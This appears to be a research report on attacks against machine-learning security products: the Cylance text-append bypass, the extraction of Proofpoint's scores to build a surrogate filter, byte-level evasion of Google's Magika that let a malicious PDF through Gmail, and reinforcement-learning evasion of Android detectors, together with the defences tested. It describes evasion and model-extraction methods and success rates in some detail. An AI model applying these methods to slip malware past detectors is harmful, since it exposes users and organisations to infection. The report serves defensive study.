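The team first tried a published list of the ten most common kinds of malware in May 2019 and reported success with all ten. They then took 384 malicious files from online collections and added the text several times to each. Cylance classified 340 of them (88.54%) as benign. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* gives a rate of over 83% for the same 384 files, probably from adding the text only once.

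Cylance's own figure was much lower. The method worked in 50% of its internal tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a note from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. The note does not explain the gap, which could come from a different choice of files or from adding the text fewer times. CERT/CC considered the attacker's effort low at either rate. An attacker who has the product can test each altered file before using it and discard the failures. If five unrelated malicious programs each had an even chance of passing, at least one would pass 97% of the time.

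Cylance also objected to the word "universal". BlackBerry Cylance (2019) first confirmed that the method could bypass "the anti-malware component of the product". Three days later, in a second statement, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) said that the method affected only one of several anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The product also had controls on memory, scripts and devices. Skylight had partly answered this objection in advance by running several altered tools on virtual machines protected by Cylance, where nothing blocked them. Skylight did not report running all 384 files this way, so the 88.54% applies only to the file scanner.

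The method can fairly be called "universal" in that it depended little on the particular malicious file, but the term overstates how far it applies to other products. Skylight tested only Cylance, and the text worked because of a bias in Cylance's model. Ashkenazy suspected that other products relying heavily on machine learning would be open to the same kind of study, "but probably not the exact same method".

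### The repair

Skylight gave Cylance no warning before it published on 18 July 2019. By 21 July, Cylance had corrected the scores that its servers computed and was about to send an update to customers' computers. It added checks for tampering to the code that measures files, added a check to the model for certain features outweighing the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Ashkenazy had expected a full repair to take much longer, because Cylance would have to choose features again, retrain the model and test it. He also warned that an attacker could easily get around a quick fix that only blocked known text.

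Cylance then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to attack the new version. SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight's techniques and some others. According to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the product detected every altered file. This is good evidence that the original method no longer worked. But the announcement omits the number of files and the false-alarm rate, and it does not say whether SE Labs reverse-engineered the new model to look for a different bias.

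SE Labs tested the enterprise product. In September 2019 Skylight reported that its method still worked against the home edition and that it had been unable to check the enterprise edition. It also published the list of text, so anyone could then have used the method against an unpatched copy without understanding the model.

CERT/CC advised customers to install the patch but not to rely on it alone. It expected the patch to stop the known text and make similar methods harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to tamper. It inferred this from successful attacks on neural networks that recognise faces or road scenes, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. It recommended that vendors keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and that customers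 add a second layer of detection, such as on their mail server.

### Copying Proofpoint's filter

Proofpoint Email Protection checks a company's incoming mail before passing it to the company's mail server. It wrote several scores into each message's header, the technical information that mail programs normally hide, so that customers could see how it had rated the message. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how outsiders could get these scores. If they wrote to an address that did not exist, the company's mail server might return the message with the scores still in the header.

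Nick Landers and Will Pearce, of the consultancy Silent Break Security, used such scores to build a copy of the filter. They presented it at the DerbyCon security conference in a talk titled *42* (2019) and published the code as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019).

According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, the team first collected emails and their Proofpoint scores. Each header contained several scores, so they used simple correlations to choose the one that best reflected Proofpoint's overall rating of the message's safety. This score was usually between 1 and 999. They then converted each email into a bag of words, which records the words in a message but not their order, and trained a neural network to predict the score from it.

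The team could query the trained network, a surrogate for the real product, without sending more mail. They searched for the words that raised or lowered its score the most, then used what they learned to write malicious emails that received better scores from the real product.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of copying model extraction. Some attackers start with data similar to the target's training data. Others start with none and invent inputs, refining them according to the target's answers. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes a version that needs fewer queries. The attacker trains a first copy, finds inputs on which it is uncertain and submits those to the target next, because the answers improve the copy most.

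A good copy gives the same output as the target even when the target is wrong. If Proofpoint's filter gave high scores to any message containing some harmless word, the attacker would want the copy to do the same, because the attacker is looking for such mistakes.

The copy can also predict scores well while weighting the wrong words. Suppose two words often appear together in safe emails, but the real filter counts only one of them. A copy trained on those emails may give weight to both, and an attacker who adds only the one the filter ignores gains nothing. The attacker therefore still has to test the words on the real product.

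### Why a score reveals more than a label

The toy detector showed that an attacker who sees scores can work out weights by subtraction. The advantage grows with the number of features. Suppose that an email filter's score is a constant plus a weight for each of 1,000 words:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{1000} w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if word $j$ appears in the email and 0 otherwise. Each scored email gives the attacker one equation. There are 1,001 unknowns, so the attacker can solve for all of them with 1,001 suitably different emails if the scores are exact.

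A label carries at most one bit of information, because it has only two possible values. If each weight could take any of 1,000 values, identifying all 1,000 weights would require about $1000 \times \log_2 1000 \approx 10{,}000$ bits, and so at least 10,000 labels. A score between 1 and 999 carries up to about ten bits.

In practice the difference is larger, because most labels are easy to predict. If a filter passes 99% of ordinary mail, the label on an ordinary email gives only about 0.08 bits on average. An attacker who sees only labels has to search for messages close to the threshold, where the label is uncertain. Scores are informative even for ordinary messages because they show how far each one is from the threshold, so Pearce and Landers could learn from a collection of scored emails without finding the threshold first.

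Real filters are more complicated than a weighted sum, so a copy of one needs more data and remains approximate.

### Proofpoint's answer

MITRE, the non-profit that runs the public list of known software flaws, published the problem in March 2020 as CVE-2019-20634. Proofpoint replied that the copied score came from a spam engine called MLX, which did not look for viruses or malware, and that the product did not use this score directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, and Proofpoint considered that engine safe from this kind of copying.

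Proofpoint also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. That would soon make a copy of the rules outdated, but the weights of individual words may not have changed as quickly. The company advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached their servers, so that senders would not receive scores. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, which Proofpoint said would not make the product less effective.

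Public records differ on how far the attack got. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, says the team's malicious emails went undetected. MITRE's entry says only that an attacker could write emails that receive better scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". A better score would not guarantee delivery if the product did not use the copied score directly. Neither record gives the number of emails the team sent or the share that arrived, so the success rate is unknown.

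The Proofpoint flaw has a severity of 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. The rating comes from a standard formula, whose inputs here describe an attack that is difficult to carry out, leaks a little confidential information and has no effect on integrity. It therefore covers the leaked scores but not any malicious mail that an attacker might use them to deliver. The Cylance bypass had a measured success rate, but it has no entry in the list and CERT/CC's note leaves its severity blank, so a defender can't compare the two problems by official severity.

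Researchers carried out both attacks. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, distinguishes incidents from exercises. PromptRiskDB, which republishes case records from the catalogue, classes both the Proofpoint attack and the Cylance attack in *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* as exercises. The cases show that outsiders could learn how these products made decisions, but they are not evidence that criminals used either method or that any customer was attacked because of it.

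### What each team knew

Skylight had white-box access in the strict sense. Pearce and Landers had black-box access, but with scores.

| Kind of knowledge | Skylight, on Cylance | Pearce and Landers, on Proofpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set | Read from the code, with text stored as hashes | Guessed to be the words in the email |
| Training data | None | Emails with Proofpoint's scores as a substitute |
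| Model type | Read from the code | Guessed, with a neural network as the copy |
| Parameters | All, from the installed product | None, only the copy's own |
| Scores | Unlimited, on their own computer | One set for each email whose header they had |
| Surrounding pipeline | The list of exceptions | Little, though other engines could still block a message |

Cylance would have gained little by removing scores from its logs, because Skylight soon found the code that computed them. Hiding the names of the exceptions would probably have helped more, since the team saw the name of the game and didn't have to guess what the hashes stood for. Proofpoint could close its leak more completely by removing the scores from its headers, because the attack depended on them. An attacker could still send test messages to a protected account and see which ones arrived, but would learn only labels, not scores.

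Patents and talks are harder to control. According to ATLAS, attackers can search for publications by a company's staff, and company blogs often contain more practical detail than academic papers do. A company can't withdraw a published patent, and it gives talks partly to win customers. These sources only helped Skylight's team find their way around code they already had.

Skylight's rate of 88.54% is far higher than the 12% that Anderson's team reached for ransomware with labels alone. This suggests that having a full copy of the detector helps an attacker a great deal, but the models, files and permitted changes also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge.

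### Finding important features without the product

In their Black Hat Europe talk *Bypassing NGAV for Fun and Profit*, Meir and Rosenberg (2020) described a way to find out which features matter without reverse-engineering the product. "NGAV" stands for next-generation antivirus, a marketing term for products such as Cylance. Both speakers worked for Deep Instinct, a Cylance competitor whose product Ashkenazy had listed as possibly vulnerable to an attack like his.

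They ran explainability algorithms on a publicly available malware classifier to estimate how much each feature contributed to its verdict on a particular file. They then altered the most important features one by one, including the file's checksum, timestamp and list of imported functions. The resulting malware evaded both the public classifier and commercial products.

In *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) found that classifiers with different features and training data still relied on a similar set of important features, which is why the method carries over. They also warned that making a classifier easier to interpret can make it easier to attack.

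A vendor can't stop this by protecting its logs or encrypting its model, because the attacker learns from someone else's model. However, the attacker doesn't learn the product's weights or threshold, and can't be sure that an altered file will pass until the real product has scanned it. The talk's published summary names Cylance as an example of a product the method can bypass, but gives neither the version nor a success rate. If the version was released after the repair, the result would support CERT/CC's prediction that the remaining features left room for tampering.

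### When a copy agrees with the product but misses the boundary

Researchers have since copied commercial antivirus products using only the labels the products return. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) cites earlier studies whose copies agreed closely with the real products. Those studies used active learning, which means choosing each query for what its answer will add to the copy. The paper also cites evidence that static checks still provide most of the detection in commercial antivirus software, so a copy of the static part covers much of what an attacker must evade.

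*Breaking the Black Box* argues, however, that high agreement does not prove that the copy has learned the product's decision boundary. Suppose a copy agrees with a product on 9,800 of 10,000 test files, or 98%. Most of the files are obviously harmless or obviously malicious, and only 400 lie near the boundary. If all 200 disagreements are among those 400, the copy matches the product on only half of them. An attacker's altered files tend to lie near the boundary, because the attacker starts with a file that the product flags and changes it until it passes.

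The study's copy is therefore also meant to learn which bytes of a file the verdict depends on. This is difficult because the product returns only "malicious" or "benign", and a verdict may depend on a few bytes in a large file. A copy that misses those bytes can still do well on an ordinary test set, but an attacker who relies on it will alter the wrong part of the file. An attacker who has installed the product can correct such mistakes by scanning each altered file locally.

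## Gmail's file-type model, open weights inside a larger scanner

Anyone could install Cylance's product and take it apart, but Gmail scans attachments on Google's servers, where outsiders can't read the code or models. In February 2024, however, Google released one of those models as free software. The model, Magika, is a neural network that identifies file types, and Gmail ran it with the same parameters as the public copy. Nasr and colleagues, a team from Google and Google DeepMind, used the public copy to get a malicious PDF through Gmail. They then tested several defences, and Gmail adopted the one that worked best.

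### What Magika decides

Magika is one of the routers that choose a scanner for each attachment. It identifies the file's type, such as PDF or JavaScript, but not whether the file is malicious. A file's name and header are poor guides to its type because the sender can change both (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, *Magika*, 2024).

Magika reads 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever its length, taking 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. In bulk scans, it takes about six milliseconds per file on a single processor. Its network gives a probability to each of 113 file types, and Magika picks the most probable type among those that reach a threshold, which its makers set separately for each type. If none does, Magika labels the file as plain text or unknown.

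Fratantonio and colleagues trained the network on 24 million files. On 1.2 million others, it reached an average F1 score of 99%, a measure that reflects both the files of a type that the tool misses and the files it wrongly assigns to that type. The best older tool scored 88%, even counting only the types it supported. According to Google's *Magika AI powered fast and efficient file type identification* (2024), Magika routes hundreds of billions of files a week from Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing to the right scanners. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that it sends Office scanners several million files a day that the older methods would not have sent them.

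These figures describe files that nobody had altered to fool the model. Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers could use the open weights to find small changes that would make Magika misidentify a file, and that making it resist such attacks would take significant work. Gmail still added Magika to its existing file-type checks because it was more accurate on many important types.

### Why misrouting a file can be easier than fooling the scanner

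A PDF scanner looks for the malicious part of a PDF, so an attacker has to disguise that part and keep it working, which takes skill and time. The attacker can get past Magika by changing bytes elsewhere in the file. Most wrong labels would do, because most of the other 112 types would send the file to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs.

The effect on the whole system is easy to calculate. Let $r$ be the chance that the router picks the right scanner for a malicious file, $d$ the chance that the right scanner catches it, and $w$ the chance that a wrong one does:

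$$P(\text{caught}) = r\,d + (1-r)\,w$$

Suppose the right scanner catches 95% of malicious files and a wrong one catches 5%. If the router picks the right scanner 99% of the time, the system catches about 94%. If an attacker can cut the router's accuracy to 10%, the system catches 14%. Even a perfect PDF scanner would raise that only to 14.5%, so the defender would gain almost nothing from improving the scanner before fixing the router.

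Routing was a weak point long before anyone used a neural network for it. In 2012, Jana and Shmatikov's *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* called file processing the "weakest link" of malware defence. They took simple, well-known viruses and changed only the surrounding file, so that antivirus software got its type or structure wrong. They found 45 ways of doing this, and each of the 36 products they tested was vulnerable to some of them. Three also got past Gmail's scanner, although Jana and Shmatikov did not know which scanner Gmail used.

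Criminals and spies have exploited the same weakness with polyglots, files that are valid in two or more formats. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found 15 real attacks that used them. They also cite a test in which four leading commercial products detected none of 199 malicious files that were both a JPEG picture and a Java program. They suspect, but can't prove, that the products identified each file as a picture and never examined the program. Magika has a similar limitation because it returns only one type for each file.

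Jana and Shmatikov expected that running every scanner on every file would add unacceptable overhead. To reduce this, Koch and colleagues suggest using a separate model to pick out likely polyglots and send only those to several scanners. This would help against files that really have two formats, but not necessarily against the kind Nasr's team made, an ordinary PDF with a few bytes changed to mislead the router.

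### Five bytes, then thirteen

The team first had to find out whether Gmail used the public version of Magika. They sent several files through Gmail, which behaved as it would with the public version. They therefore had white-box access to one model in an otherwise hidden pipeline.

They tested their attack on 1,130 files, ten of each type. They used a method that others had developed to find text that overrides a chatbot's safety training. At each step, the program uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect Magika's output. It tries various new values for those bytes and keeps the change that most increases the model's error. It repeats this until Magika outputs the wrong type.

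In the first experiment, the program could change any byte, even if the file would no longer open. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify about 90% of the files, and changing fewer than three was enough for over half. Nasr and colleagues point out that it is fairer to compare the number of changed bytes with the 1,536 bytes Magika reads than with the size of the whole file. Five bytes are about 0.3% of those 1,536.

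The team then required the altered files to remain valid, and tested seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG, JavaScript and ELF, the format of Linux programs. They changed only parts that the receiving software ignores or doesn't depend on, such as comments and descriptive text. Changing 13 bytes now succeeded 90% of the time in every format. With more changes, all the files got past Magika, though Office files needed the most changes.

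The attacker had to change only a few more bytes to keep the files valid. The gap that Pierazzi and colleagues describe between feature space and problem space hardly exists here, because Magika's features are the file's bytes, so changing the features changes the file. The attacker only has to choose bytes that don't matter to the receiving software, and according to Nasr and colleagues, most common binary formats can hold more than a thousand such bytes near the beginning of the file.

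The success rates measure how often Magika named the wrong type, not how often malware reached a victim. The 1,130 files came from Magika's own test set. Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded from that set any file from VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products, if even one product flagged it, so most of the test files were probably harmless. The files in the Gmail demonstration were the only ones for which Nasr's team checked that the malicious function survived.

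### A malicious PDF in Gmail

The team got Gmail's permission before the demonstration and sent files only to an account they owned. They chose a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, because Gmail's first check would probably have stopped a well-known one.

The team also removed the file's extension, because Gmail refuses any attachment whose name ends in .exe and appeared to send any file ending in .pdf straight to the PDF scanner, however Magika classified it. They altered the file to mislead older file-type tools as well as Magika, and Gmail delivered it.

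A victim would then have received a file without an extension, which many people would not know how to open. The PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, opened it normally because that system identifies files by their content. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to add the extension.

The demonstration shows that a malicious file could pass through the whole pipeline under these conditions. It used only one PDF, so it gives no success rate for Gmail. The team also reports no result for the same PDF sent without an extension but with its bytes unchanged. Because popular scanners missed the PDF, it is hard to know how much of the success came from fooling Magika. The extension rule, which involves no machine learning, would have defeated the attack if the team had kept the original filename.

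### Defences that fail against enough surrogates

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system. They did not expect to make it impossible to fool, which researchers have failed to do for any such model in over a decade. Unlike Chrome, Gmail could keep its own version of the model on its servers and publish a different one.

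The team assumed that the attacker knew about each defence, had Magika's design and training code, and could collect similar files and train any number of surrogate models. Only the private model's parameters and any deliberate secrets stayed hidden. The team wanted to know how often attacks would transfer from the surrogates to the private model.

The simplest defence is to retrain the model from a different random starting point and keep the new version private. Against this defence, an attacker who used one surrogate model and changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time. When the attacker used many surrogates together, the success rate approached that of an attack on the private model itself. A change that fools many surrogates at once probably depends on something every model learns from such files, rather than on an accident of one surrogate's training.

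Giving the private model a different architecture made it even harder for an attacker with one surrogate to transfer attacks to it. Training surrogates with varied architectures raised the attacker's success rate, although the team notes that this does not guarantee evasion.

The team also tried having the private model read its 1,536 bytes from slightly different positions, which the attacker did not know. This greatly reduced the success rate of an attacker with one surrogate, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions reached a rate above 90%. The attacker could also train fewer surrogates by first sending the private model test files with their contents shifted by various amounts and using its answers to narrow down the positions. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of secret, because an attacker who can query the model can extract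 it.

The team used adversarial training, which does not depend on a secret, to teach the private model to identify files correctly after up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes had been changed. This worked against changes of the size used in training, but attacks with larger changes soon succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on unaltered files also fell, from 99% to 97% when training used 10-byte changes and to below 90% with 15-byte changes. A loss of two percentage points would mean two billion more mistakes for every hundred billion files. The real number would depend on the mix of files, since the test set has the same number of each type and Gmail's traffic does not.

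The last of these defences changed the public model instead of the private one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, had studied companies that keep a large model on a server and release a smaller version for phones. They found that the released model made the server's model easier to attack. Attacks transfer when the two models have similar gradients, so that a change which misleads one tends to mislead the other. Their remedy, similarity unpairing, trains the public model a little further with a penalty for this similarity:

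$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{xe}}\big(f_{\text{public}}(x), y\big) + \lambda \, C\big(\nabla_x f_{\text{private}},\, \nabla_x f_{\text{public}}\big)$$

The first term is the usual training error for a file $x$ of type $y$. The second measures how closely the two models' gradients point in the same direction, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Nasr's team found that adding the second term hardly affected the public model's accuracy and made the model less useful to an attacker who had nothing else. But an attacker who knew about the defence could train more models in the same way and attack them all together, which raised the success rate again. Hong and colleagues had left open whether releasing several slightly different models would weaken the defence further, which matters for any project that, like Magika, publishes new versions.

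### A cipher in front of the model

Against every defence that relied on differences between the models, the attacker could train surrogates that covered the likely differences. Nasr and colleagues therefore looked for a way to give the private model far more possible variations than an attacker could try. They chose AES, a widely used cipher that scrambles data with a secret key.

AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so Magika's 1,536 bytes make 96 blocks. In each round, the cipher replaces every byte using a fixed table, moves bytes around, mixes them together and combines the result with part of the key. Normal encryption uses at least ten rounds, after which changing one byte of the input block changes the whole output block in a way that looks random. A neural network could then learn very little about file types, because similar blocks would look unrelated after encryption.

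The team used a single round, which they found had little effect on accuracy, while more rounds reduced it considerably. In a standard full round, a changed byte affects only four of the 16 bytes in its block, and much of the original pattern therefore survives in scrambled form. Gmail's engineers can train the model to recognise these patterns in data scrambled with their key. An attacker's surrogate, trained with a different key, learns different patterns, and a change that makes the surrogate misclassify a file usually turns into a different change when scrambled with Gmail's key. The team also scrambled each block separately, because linking each block to the one before it, as ciphers often do, harmed the model too much. Scrambling adds less than a millionth of a second per file.

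To test the defence, the team gave the attacker 512 surrogates, each trained with a different key. The attacker searched for changes that fooled all of them, then tried those changes on a model with another key. With 50 changed bytes, about 20% of the attacks succeeded. Some of these may not have been real transfers, because changing many bytes at random also makes the model err. The original attack succeeded 90% of the time with five changed bytes, but comparing the two results somewhat overstates the defence's benefit, since the original attacker had the target's own parameters. The key still clearly helped, because an attacker with many surrogates could have fooled a model that Gmail had merely retrained almost as easily.

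Others had already put a secret key in front of image classifiers. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) divides an image into blocks and shuffles the pixels within each block in an order set by a key. A block of 16 pixels has $16!$ possible orders, or about 21 trillion. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a similar method and states that its protection assumes the key stays secret. Having many possible keys protects a model only if a wrong guess doesn't help the attacker, so the defense has to be tested by letting the attacker train on wrong keys, as Nasr's team did. Nasr and colleagues suspect that their method works because file types differ so clearly that the patterns survive the scrambling. They don't know whether it would suit tasks with subtler differences, and telling malicious files from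 harmless ones of the same type may well be such a task.

### What the key leaves open

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who searches the private model directly, without surrogates, does better than one who relies on transfer. They do not say how many queries this would take against Gmail. Such an attacker could send altered files to their own account and see which ones arrived. Each attempt would give only a label from the whole pipeline, so the attacker would not know whether a blocked file had failed to fool Magika or had been caught by another check. Google would also receive every attempt and could limit them.

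An attacker who stole the key and the private model would be in the same position as Nasr's team before the repair. Google could choose a new key but would have to retrain the model, because the old one recognises only patterns scrambled with the old key. Fratantonio and colleagues trained the original Magika in just under seven days on one computer with a single graphics card, so replacing the key is much more work than changing a password but quite practical for Google.

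Carlini and colleagues' condition that queries must not reveal the secret remains untested for this key. The team reports only attackers who guess at random, not attackers who try to work out the key from Gmail's answers. A single round of AES is far too weak to protect data from someone who can see the scrambled bytes, but here the attacker sees only the outcome of the scan, which reveals much less. That may still not protect the key, since the hidden byte positions also seemed safe until the team sent test files to find them.

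The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who has a thousand free bytes in a PDF's comments can change 500 as easily as five. The measure is useful for comparing defences with each other, but a result of 20% at 50 bytes doesn't mean an attacker would stop at 50.

Computing time is closer to a real obstacle. If each surrogate took as long to train as the original Magika, training 512 of them would take one computer more than nine years. But the original went through its training data 30 times, and Fratantonio and colleagues report that it was already very accurate after the first few passes. At one pass each, or about five and a half hours, 512 surrogates would take about four months on one computer or a day and a half on eighty. That would deter most criminals but not a government, which would still have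 only a modest success rate.

### Should a detector's model be public?

Publishing Magika helped the attacker in this case. Because Nasr's team had the weights, they could calculate the best changes on their own computers and needed Gmail only to confirm that it used those weights. With a private model, they would have had to train surrogates without knowing the design, or send Gmail many files.

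However, Jana and Shmatikov got files past Gmail in 2012 without any of its code, and they considered secrecy a weak defence for file processing. Publication also let outsiders find mistakes. In July 2024, more than a year before Nasr's study came out, *TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples* (lebr0nli, 2024) reported a working Linux program that Magika identified as an image with complete confidence. Magika's developers replied that the next version already identified the file correctly, and proposed adding it to their tests. They also said that fully protecting Magika against such attacks was "likely an impossible task".

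Nasr and colleagues argue that open release lets researchers study real systems and develop better defences. Their study is weaker support for this than it seems. They worked at Google, several of them had built Magika, and Gmail's staff cooperated, so Google could have asked them to attack a private model. The report from lebr0nli is better evidence, because lebr0nli was outside the project and needed only the public copy.

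Google's mistake was to run the same model in Gmail that it had published. Nasr and colleagues say that once Gmail's model differs from the public one by a secret key, the public version gives an attacker no advantage. That claim goes further than their evidence, which comes from one method of attack, and they accept that files made against entirely unrelated models might still get through. But it is reasonable to think that the public version is now much less useful to someone attacking Gmail.

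Other users of Magika are less well protected. The project's public page, *Magika*, lists VirusTotal and the malware-sharing service abuse.ch among the services that have integrated it. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports over a million downloads a month and more than 200 supported file types, but no tests against deliberate evasion. Any organisation that uses the published weights to route suspicious files is in the position Gmail was in before the repair. It can send each file to the scanner that matches the file's extension as well as to the one Magika picks, which would have stopped an attacker who kept the .pdf ending. To add a key, it would have to train its own model. Nasr and colleagues have released the code for their defence, but the training data is proprietary, so the organisation would first have to collect millions of files.

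## An Android experiment on what ignorance of the features costs an attacker

The attacks on Chrome, Cylance, Proofpoint and Gmail differed in product, file type and the changes the researchers could make, as well as in how much the researchers knew, so comparing their success rates can't isolate the effect of knowledge. An August 2026 preprint by McFadden and colleagues comes closer to isolating it. They ran one attack program, REPLICANT, against many Android malware detectors and varied how well the attacker had guessed each detector's model type, feature set and training period.

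An attacker who guessed all of these correctly got 96.6% of malicious apps past the detector, with at most 20 submissions per app. One who guessed them all wrong still got 73.0% past it.

### Learning when to edit and when to submit

REPLICANT disguises malware by adding code from harmless apps. It uses thousands of pieces that earlier researchers had extracted, which McFadden and colleagues call gadgets. The detectors use yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission or calls a certain Android function. A gadget can change some features from 0 to 1 but can't change any from 1 to 0, because the malware's own code remains.

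The attacker first trains a surrogate detector, then trains an agent to evade it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives the app's current features, as the surrogate measures them, and either adds a gadget or submits the app. The attempt ends when a submission is classified as benign, or after 100 steps. The program rules out gadgets that clash with earlier ones or add no new feature, and it prevents the agent from resubmitting an unchanged app.

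The agent earns 100 points for evading the detector and loses one point for each gadget it adds and each failed submission. If it adds three gadgets, fails, adds two more and succeeds, it earns 100 − 5 − 1 = 94 points. Submitting after every gadget would have earned 91, and submitting once at the end would have earned 95. But the agent has no advance information about how many gadgets an app needs, and each unnecessary one lowers its score, so it has to learn which gadgets work and when an app is likely to pass.

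Early in training almost every submission fails, so the agent could learn never to submit. To discourage this, the team forced a submission at every tenth step and gave no reward or penalty for it.

After about 25,000 practice attempts, the agent has a policy, a rule for choosing the next move from an app's features. The attacker then applies the policy to new malware and submits the results to the real target, which returns only a label. These labels do not change the policy. If the label is "malicious", the agent adds more code and tries again, up to a limit of 20 submissions.

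### Pairing surrogates with targets

The data came from 224,965 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about a tenth of them malware. McFadden and colleagues randomly split each training year's apps in half. They trained the surrogate and the agent on one half and the target on the other, so the attacker never had the target's training files.

They used seven kinds of model: a linear model, a version of it designed to resist evasion, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and four neural networks. Each could use any of three feature sets.

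| Feature set | Number of features | What it covers | Gadgets that change at least one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 10,000 | Permissions, calls to Android functions, hardware, network addresses and other declared properties | 3,143 |
| APIGraph | 11,912 | Much the same, but with similar function calls grouped together | 4,804 |
| RAMDA | 379 | A small part of what Drebin covers | 1,739 |

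The surrogate and the target each use one of seven models, one of three feature sets and one of two training years, which gives $7^2 \times 3^2 \times 2^2 = 1{,}764$ pairs. The team repeated the experiment ten times with different random choices.

The test malware came from the year after the target's training data, as it would for a deployed product. The team used only malware that all seven detectors had caught, so that every attack started from the same files and none got credit for evading a detector that would have missed the malware anyway. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022 even before anyone altered it.

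### What a wrong guess costs

The table compares two ways of using the same trained agent. In the first, the agent attacks the target directly and can keep altering an app after each failure. In the second, a classic transfer attack, the agent alters each app until it evades the surrogate, and the attacker then sends the finished app to the target.

| What differs between surrogate and target | Success of the learned policy | Queries per app | Success of ready-made samples |
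|---|---|---|---|
| Only the individual training apps | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Training year | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Model type | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| Feature set | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| Model type, feature set and training year | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| Average over all 1,764 pairs | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

Using a surrogate from the wrong year did not reduce the attacker's success. Guessing the wrong model type reduced it by 9.2 percentage points, and guessing the wrong feature set reduced it by 17.8. When the attacker already had the wrong model type, also having the wrong features reduced it by about another 14 points. Keeping the feature set secret was therefore more valuable than keeping the model type secret.

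The toy detector from the start of the report helps to explain the loss. Suppose the attacker's surrogate does not measure whether a file contains vendor text. Adding the text then changes none of the surrogate's features, so the program rules it out as useless, although it is the one change that would work. The agent can succeed only if some other addition happens to include the text. The agent can also make the opposite mistake and add something that the surrogate measures but the target does not, which uses up a step and perhaps a submission.

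Both problems were worst with RAMDA, the smallest feature set. An agent trained on its 379 features learned about only a small part of what the larger sets measure. Agents trained on a larger set wasted many changes against RAMDA because those changes did not affect its features. RAMDA is still not a safer choice, since an attacker whose surrogate also used it got 92.5% of apps past the detector.

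A detector whose features the attacker had guessed wrong caught 21.2% of the altered apps, while one with the same model type and features as the surrogate caught 3.4%. Hiding the features raised the detection rate about sixfold, but almost four in five altered apps still got through.

Ignorance of the features also didn't slow the attacker much on the apps that got through. McFadden and colleagues report an average number of queries over all apps, including failures. If each failure used all 20 queries, successful apps took an average of about 3.0 queries when everything matched and 4.2 when everything differed. Most of the extra queries in the table would then come from apps that never passed. A limit of 20 submissions would stop those apps, but even a limit of ten would stop few of the successful ones.

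The experiment probably understates how much complete ignorance of the features would weaken an attack. All three feature sets describe an app's declared properties and code without running it, and they overlap heavily, so the attacker with the wrong features still knew what kind of information the detector used. The attack should be far weaker against a detector that monitors apps as they run, because the transplanted code is meant never to run.

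### Why the finished samples failed

Ready-made samples did poorly even when the surrogate used the same model type and features as the target. Two detectors of the same design, trained on different random halves of the same collection, disagreed on four in ten of these samples.

The agent stops as soon as the surrogate labels an app benign, so many of these samples probably lie just across the surrogate's decision boundary. If the target's boundary differs even slightly from the surrogate's, the target can catch them. Lei's team saw the same effect when pages tuned tightly to Chrome's filter failed against Bitdefender's. An attacker who continued past the boundary would probably have done better than 59.4%.

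The comparison also favours the learned policy because it had up to 20 attempts against the target, while each finished sample had one. The policy needed about three queries on average to overtake the finished samples, so much of its advantage comes from repeated attempts. Defenders can use this, because a transfer attacker who gets a single attempt is much less dangerous than one who can resubmit.

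The hardest target was DRMD, a neural network that is itself trained by reinforcement learning. When everything else differed too, the learned policy still got 41.1% of apps past DRMD, compared with 4.2% for finished samples.

### How well random changes work

McFadden and colleagues also had the program choose at random what to add and when to submit. This random version got 62.6% of apps past the target when surrogate and target matched, and 59.4% across all surrogate-target pairs. An attacker who had learned nothing about which changes worked could therefore achieve about three quarters of REPLICANT's overall success rate.

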